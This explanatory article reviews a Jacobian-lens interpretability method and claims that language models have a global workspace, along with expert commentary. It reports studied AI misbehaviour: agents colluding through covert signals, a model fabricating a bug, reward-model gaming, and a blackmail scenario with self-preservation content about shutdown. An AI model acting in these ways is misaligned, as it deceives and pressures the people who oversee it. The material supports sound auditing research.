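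The method assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. When one agent writes code and three others review it, the reviewers share concepts for ordinary reasons, and the detector does little better than guessing. Those scenarios also provided only one observation per agent. In many practical systems, agents have separate roles, so the third column may better indicate performance in deployment than the first.

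In the card game, one agent used casual remarks to tell another whether the card count was negative, neutral or hot. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the lens vectors for "Negative" and "HOT" in the receiving agent, at every position except the one that produced its answer. The agent then read 57% of negative hands as hot, compared with 2% without the swap. Swapping random pairs of tokens had no such effect, so how the agent decoded the signal depended on the content that the lens identified.

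### Auditing agents with different readouts

A long transcript produces far more word lists than a person can read, so developers increasingly use AI agents for audits. Anthropic's researchers gave an Opus 4.6 agent 18 claims about six transcripts and let it request a readout at any position. A judge scored each answer out of ten, with half the points for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

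With the J-lens's top 25 words at a single layer, the agent did modestly better than with sparse autoencoder features on four claims and worse on one. It did about as well as with an NLA on four of the six transcripts. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 with the J-lens, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 with the NLA. This comparison favours the NLA because the correct answers came from the earlier NLA study.

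In one of these two transcripts, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka". The agent with the J-lens found no Russian words that early and rejected the claim. A test that doesn't depend on a readout suggests the agent was probably wrong, because the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

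On the other transcript, the agent had to judge whether the model suspected it was being evaluated. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the agent called its evidence suggestive but far from conclusive. It lost points for this, although caution seems reasonable given those three words.

Finding out what is wrong with a model is harder than checking a given claim about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents this harder task, using a version of the organism that tries to please its reward model. Agents with sparse autoencoders found features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. A successful agent with an NLA typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description of this as a known reward-model bias.

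The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual biases. Running the same open-ended audit with the J-lens would show whether its word lists are enough for an agent that doesn't know what to look for.

### From a suspicious word to a finding

An auditor who reads the top ten words at 25 layers of a 5,000-token transcript has 1.25 million words to look through. Some will seem sinister in any transcript. If the auditor builds an explanation from those words, the same readout can't also confirm it. A fair test would be to choose the words in advance and count them in comparable innocent transcripts.

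A word that often accompanies bad behaviour may still be weak evidence of it. In the collusion study, the suspicious words appeared in 86% of colluders and 33% of honest agents. If one agent in a hundred colludes, finding such a word raises the probability of collusion from 1% to only about 2.6%, because honest agents are much more common. This may justify examining an agent more closely, but not accusing it of collusion.

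A word list also doesn't show whom or what a word refers to. "Fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 processed a staged scenario, when Opus 4.5 processed fabricated search results, and when Opus 4.6 was about to fabricate a bug. In the first two cases the model had apparently noticed someone else's deception, while in the third it was planning its own. A list without suspicious words can't rule out misalignment, since some computation bypasses the lens.

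These problems matter less when the readout only has to suggest what to investigate, because a wrong suggestion wastes little more than the time spent checking it. In the case of the Russian reply, the NLA descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language, and they could verify these without trusting the NLA.

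The J-lens gave a similar lead on a sparse autoencoder feature. The J-lens words for the feature's direction were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", which suggested that it detects fabricated content, and it did respond to hoax science papers. It was most active on technical prose, including passages about neutron capture and the Hubble constant, so a researcher with only these examples might have labelled it "scientific writing". The feature was also active on the blackmail prompt, where suppressing it reduced the number of responses that called the scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50.

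## The claim that readable content forms a global workspace

An auditor could rely more on a lens's words if models did most of their deliberate reasoning with the content those words name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues for something close to this. Its central claim is that a model has a small set of representations that it can put into words, that many circuits share, and that it uses for reports and flexible reasoning, while routine processing happens elsewhere.

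The claim borrows from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in 1988. The theory describes the brain as specialised processors, such as those for vision, language or movement, that work in parallel and mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them, so the person can talk about it and reason with it. The workspace holds very little at once, and entry is abrupt. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity either dies away or surges across many brain regions, an event neuroscientists call ignition.

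Global workspace theory is about access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, action and speech. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. Anthropic's researchers make claims only about access and take no position on whether models have subjective experience. They also don't claim that a transformer copies the brain's architecture. A transformer has no obviously separate processors, and information passes through its layers once, whereas feedback loops sustain activity in the brain.

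*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three responses from outside experts invited by Anthropic. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, wrote one. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote another. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third, the invited review.

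### How much the workspace holds

Roughly 25 lens vectors are active in the middle layers, which suggests a small workspace, though they may not represent 25 separate thoughts. To measure capacity more directly, Anthropic's researchers had Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words. At each comma, they checked which list words appeared in the J-lens's top 25 at any workspace layer.

When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present, and that number stayed the same as the list grew. A single layer held only one or two, so the model seems to hold more by keeping different words at different layers.

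Lists of related words gave a very different result. After "shark" alone, the lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When all 80 words came from one category, the lens showed nearly all of them by the time the model had read the first few, including words still to come. When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category, and that the lens displayed this as many of the category's members.

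Dehaene and Naccache had thought 25 concepts were too many, since human working memory holds about three or four items, and they find the smaller number of coherent ideas closer to global workspace theory. Butlin and colleagues warn that the lens may undercount, because it can't detect concepts that have no single-token name. The capacity limit also matters less to a language model than to a person, because attention can still retrieve a word from an earlier position after it drops out of the lens at a later one.

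If the workspace has limited capacity, two tasks should also compete for it. The researchers told the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits and farm animals. Where one appeared in the lens, the other did too in 46% of cases, close to the 53% expected if they were independent. When the second task was to work out 3² − 2, the fruit and the answer appeared at the same token in only 9% of cases, against an expected 29%. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% without the fruit task. The tasks do compete, but mostly by using different tokens, with a modest drop in how often the answer appears at all.

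### Whether content enters abruptly

In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had demonstrated ignition in the J-space. The final paper includes the experiment with blended country names, in which activations switched sharply between two countries from about 38% of the way through the model's layers.

An average over many sentences could hide what happens in each one, so Anthropic's researchers also looked at individual trials with the most ambiguous blend. In early layers, most activations lay about halfway between the two countries. By the middle of the network, the part along the two lens vectors was usually close to one country, while the rest of the activation was often still in between. Deeper in the workspace layers, both parts had settled on one country.

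The rest of the activation also settles, only slightly later and less sharply, so the abrupt change isn't specific to readable content. An ordinary image classifier, which has no workspace, can also turn a mixed input into a definite category.

The experiment also tests a different threshold from the one in the brain studies. The model always received a country and had to settle on which one, whereas ignition determines whether a faint stimulus enters awareness. Dehaene and Naccache propose a closer test for models that process images. Researchers would gradually raise an image's contrast and check whether its content suddenly appears in the J-space while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast.

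### Whether many circuits share it

For broadcast, Anthropic's researchers first measured how strongly the next MLP block responds to a direction v of length one:

gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(u)‖ over random directions u

J-lens vectors had a gain of about 1 in the early layers and roughly 10 in the workspace layers, and the gain fell again near the output. The directions that individual neurons write to had a gain near 1 throughout. The researchers also compared each neuron's input weights with equal numbers of lens vectors and neuron directions. A lens vector was the best match for about 15% of neurons before the workspace layers and for 60% to 65% within them.

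Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens should be expected to pick out influential directions, whether or not these belong to a shared workspace. A small example shows why. Suppose an active neuron reads along a = (0, 1) and writes b = (2, 0), and the unembedding vector for a word is w = (1, 0). The lens vector for that word is

w + (b · w) a = (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2)

The neuron doesn't respond to w, but it responds strongly to the lens vector, because the derivative adds the neuron's reading direction. Some of the tenfold gain must come from this.

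Features from a sparse autoencoder are a partial check, because their directions don't come from derivatives. The features most closely aligned with a few lens vectors had the highest gain, and in the early workspace layers their gain exceeded that of the lens vectors. However, the researchers used the lens to decide which features were aligned. A stricter control would take random directions at the final layer and carry them back through the same averaged Jacobian. If the MLP amplified those just as much, the gain would have little to do with words.

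Broadcast also requires attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, to move content between token positions. The researchers selected the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers, based on how strongly they copy lens vectors without confusing one with another. When the researchers rotated all the lens vectors together, which keeps the angles between them, no heads copied the rotated set comparably well, so the selected heads are tuned to the lens directions themselves.

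Switching off these heads lowered the model's rate of reporting an injected thought from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not lower it. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

The injection was in the question and the report was in the answer, so attention had to carry the content between them. The report therefore unsurprisingly fails without the heads that copy lens vectors best, but it is informative that so few heads carry most of the content. The result shows that the content reaches one task, but it doesn't show that the content reaches many circuits at once. Butlin and colleagues add that the heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space.

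### Accounts of experience without the J-space

Anthropic's researchers also asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness while removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, in layers from 38% to 54% of the model's depth. Sonnet 4.5 normally answered in the language of feeling and sensation. With the directions removed, it still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in a detached, mechanical style. Another model rated the answers for experiential language, and the scores fell sharply for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Other changes of the same size left the scores near normal. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style changed.

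The removal had the same effect when the model described someone else, such as a person opening a letter from a friend who had been silent for years. The description turned into something like a log of events. Short stories also lost experiential language, with only a small drop in quality. The change in the model's reports about itself therefore may not mean that they depend on an inner state that the removal disrupts.

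The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general. During the unedited narrations, "thinking" was in the J-lens's top ten at 58% of the positions and layers examined, and "feeling" at 17%. Removing these directions could make a model less likely to write about anyone's feelings. The experiment isn't evidence that the model was reporting an experience of its own, but it doesn't rule that out.

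### Reflection training

If a model reasons with representations of what it could say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to comment. Anthropic's researchers tested this prediction by training Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They ran the model on ten thousand tasks and stopped each run at a random turn.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
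3. The original model wrote a reflection on its situation, guided by twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. No other part of the transcript counted towards the training loss.

The researchers evaluated the model on two sets of tests without asking it to reflect. The first had 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, planted one, and now had to summarise its progress. The second had 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. A judge scored dishonesty from 0 to 1. The researchers then removed the lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more prominent with training, 176 for the first set and 63 for the second.

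| Evaluation | Model | Dishonesty | Dishonesty with vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Planted bugs | Reflection-trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive roles | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deceptive roles | Reflection-trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On planted bugs, removing the vectors undid most of the improvement and left the original model's score unchanged, so general damage is unlikely to explain the loss. On deceptive roles, removing them also made the original model worse. With the vectors removed from both models, the trained one still scored 0.25 lower, about three quarters of the gap before removal, so most of the improvement on deceptive roles must come from something else.

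The prediction is also not very specific to the workspace claim, since training a model to write thoughtful passages about honesty might make it more honest whether or not it has a workspace. Nanda likes the technique but considers it weak evidence for the paper's main claims because other theories could have motivated it. Removing vectors for "honest" and "truth" might also make an admission harder to write. Training on equally long reflections about another subject would show how much of the effect depends on their content.

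### Which evidence depends on the lens

Several of these findings use the lens to define the thing they measure, so they can't independently confirm that it found a workspace:

| Finding | Role of the J-lens |
|---|---|
| About 25 active vectors, under 10% of variance | Supplies the vectors counted |
| About six unrelated list words | Supplies the lists searched |
| Sharp commitment to one country | None in the main measurement |
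| Tenfold MLP amplification | Supplies the directions tested |
| Fewer reports of injected thoughts | Supplies the injected vectors and the criterion for choosing heads |
| Flatter accounts of experience | Supplies the directions removed |
| Greater honesty after reflection training | None |
| Loss of that honesty after ablation | Supplies the directions removed |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* discusses some earlier work that reached related conclusions by other methods. Janiak and colleagues found that when an input changes gradually, middle-layer activations stay stable and then jump. Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model stores facts about a person in one format while the text discusses that person and in another format afterwards. The model could use only the first format to answer explicit questions.

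Bogdan and Lindsey separate reportable from unreportable content without using a J-lens. Their result supports the idea that models have both kinds, but not the idea that the J-lens vectors mark the boundary between them.

### How far the commentators agree

Butlin and colleagues divide the claim into three, each stronger than the last. The first is that a model has some representations it can report and reason with. The second is that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The third is that this stream has the structure global workspace theory describes, including separate modules that all receive the same broadcast. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. Anthropic's researchers don't claim to have found modules, so the third goes beyond what they tried to show.

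The first claim could be true without the second. Perhaps one set of circuits handles readable content for arithmetic and another handles it for stories, with little interaction between them. A lens would find both kinds of content because both affect later words. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they have not explained how content enters the J-space.

Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results. He does not see the J-lens as a canonical way to read that memory, since sparse autoencoders or probes might recover the same content. He offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace and considers it the least interesting of the paper's claims.

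Dehaene and Naccache are the most enthusiastic, calling the finding a landmark in consciousness research. In their view, entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something, so evidence of a workspace bears directly on whether a machine is conscious. They still see large differences between language models and people, including that the models have no body, no lasting memories of past conversations, and no activity that continues without input.

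They also suggested a test based on the idea that people need awareness to link two events separated by a delay. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", and the number of words between them varies. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired performance when the gap was longer but not when the two words were adjacent. This may be only because longer gaps are harder, so the test needs a comparison with other edits that do equal damage.

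Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain whether language models have phenomenal consciousness, which may require a living body or some other condition that people meet and models don't. They think the results should modestly raise the probability that models have it.

### Models that repeat their layers

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* examines models that reuse their layers, because the brain sustains its workspace through feedback. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers sixteen times in this study. Ouro was trained to produce a readable prediction after every pass, while Huginn was trained to produce one only at the end.

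Both models had readable content that could influence their answers, but they maintained it differently. Ouro rebuilt it in each pass. On the riddle about the currency of the boot-shaped country, a lens could map the representation of "Italy" from the middle of a pass to its end, but not into the next pass, even though "Italy" was present there too. At the end of each pass, Ouro seems to convert its conclusions into a form close to output words and then encode them again, so its passes don't share one fixed set of directions for representing content.

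In Huginn, content persisted through all sixteen repetitions, which looks more like a sustained thought. However, the model receives the input again at each repetition, and the interventions indicated that it recomputed the content each time rather than storing it. Reading and editing worked only across about two repetitions. Reusing layers evidently doesn't guarantee the lasting activity that feedback provides in the brain.

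The two models also differed in what they could report. In 98% of trials, Huginn could be steered to name a different item from the one it had chosen, but it named an injected concept in none of 97 trials. Only Ouro could report injected concepts. If a workspace makes its contents generally available, a model with one of these abilities should normally have the other. The study links the difference to Ouro's training after every pass, but the models also differ in design, so this comparison alone can't isolate the cause.

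### What the words leave out

Even if the J-lens reads a real workspace, its word lists don't show how the concepts relate to each other, such as how the spider relates to its eight legs. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a model might have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. A lens with one vector for "dog" would not distinguish them.

Phrases preserve more of these relations. In the blackmail scenario, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing", which specifies an action and a target. At the timestamp of the email about the shutdown, where the model's own continuation was "2 hours ago", the lens produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". But the language model that proposes these phrases may have supplied the relations itself. Its phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the activations' variance, after a correction for directions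 that vary a lot anyway.

A single word can also mean something different to the reader than it does in the model. When "whale" appeared after the model had read only "shark", it probably reflected sea animals in general. Similarly, "murder" in the blackmail scenario might belong to a cluster of words about threats and death, even if the model never considered killing anyone.

Function words are harder still to interpret. Anthropic's researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then made its answer begin with the option it preferred less. "BUT" immediately appeared strongly in the J-lens, much more so than after factual errors or in the base model. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. The researchers describe "BUT" as an unstated objection, though it might instead reflect a qualification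 that usually follows a debatable choice. Removing the "BUT" vector and checking whether the arguments contain fewer qualifications would help decide between the two readings.
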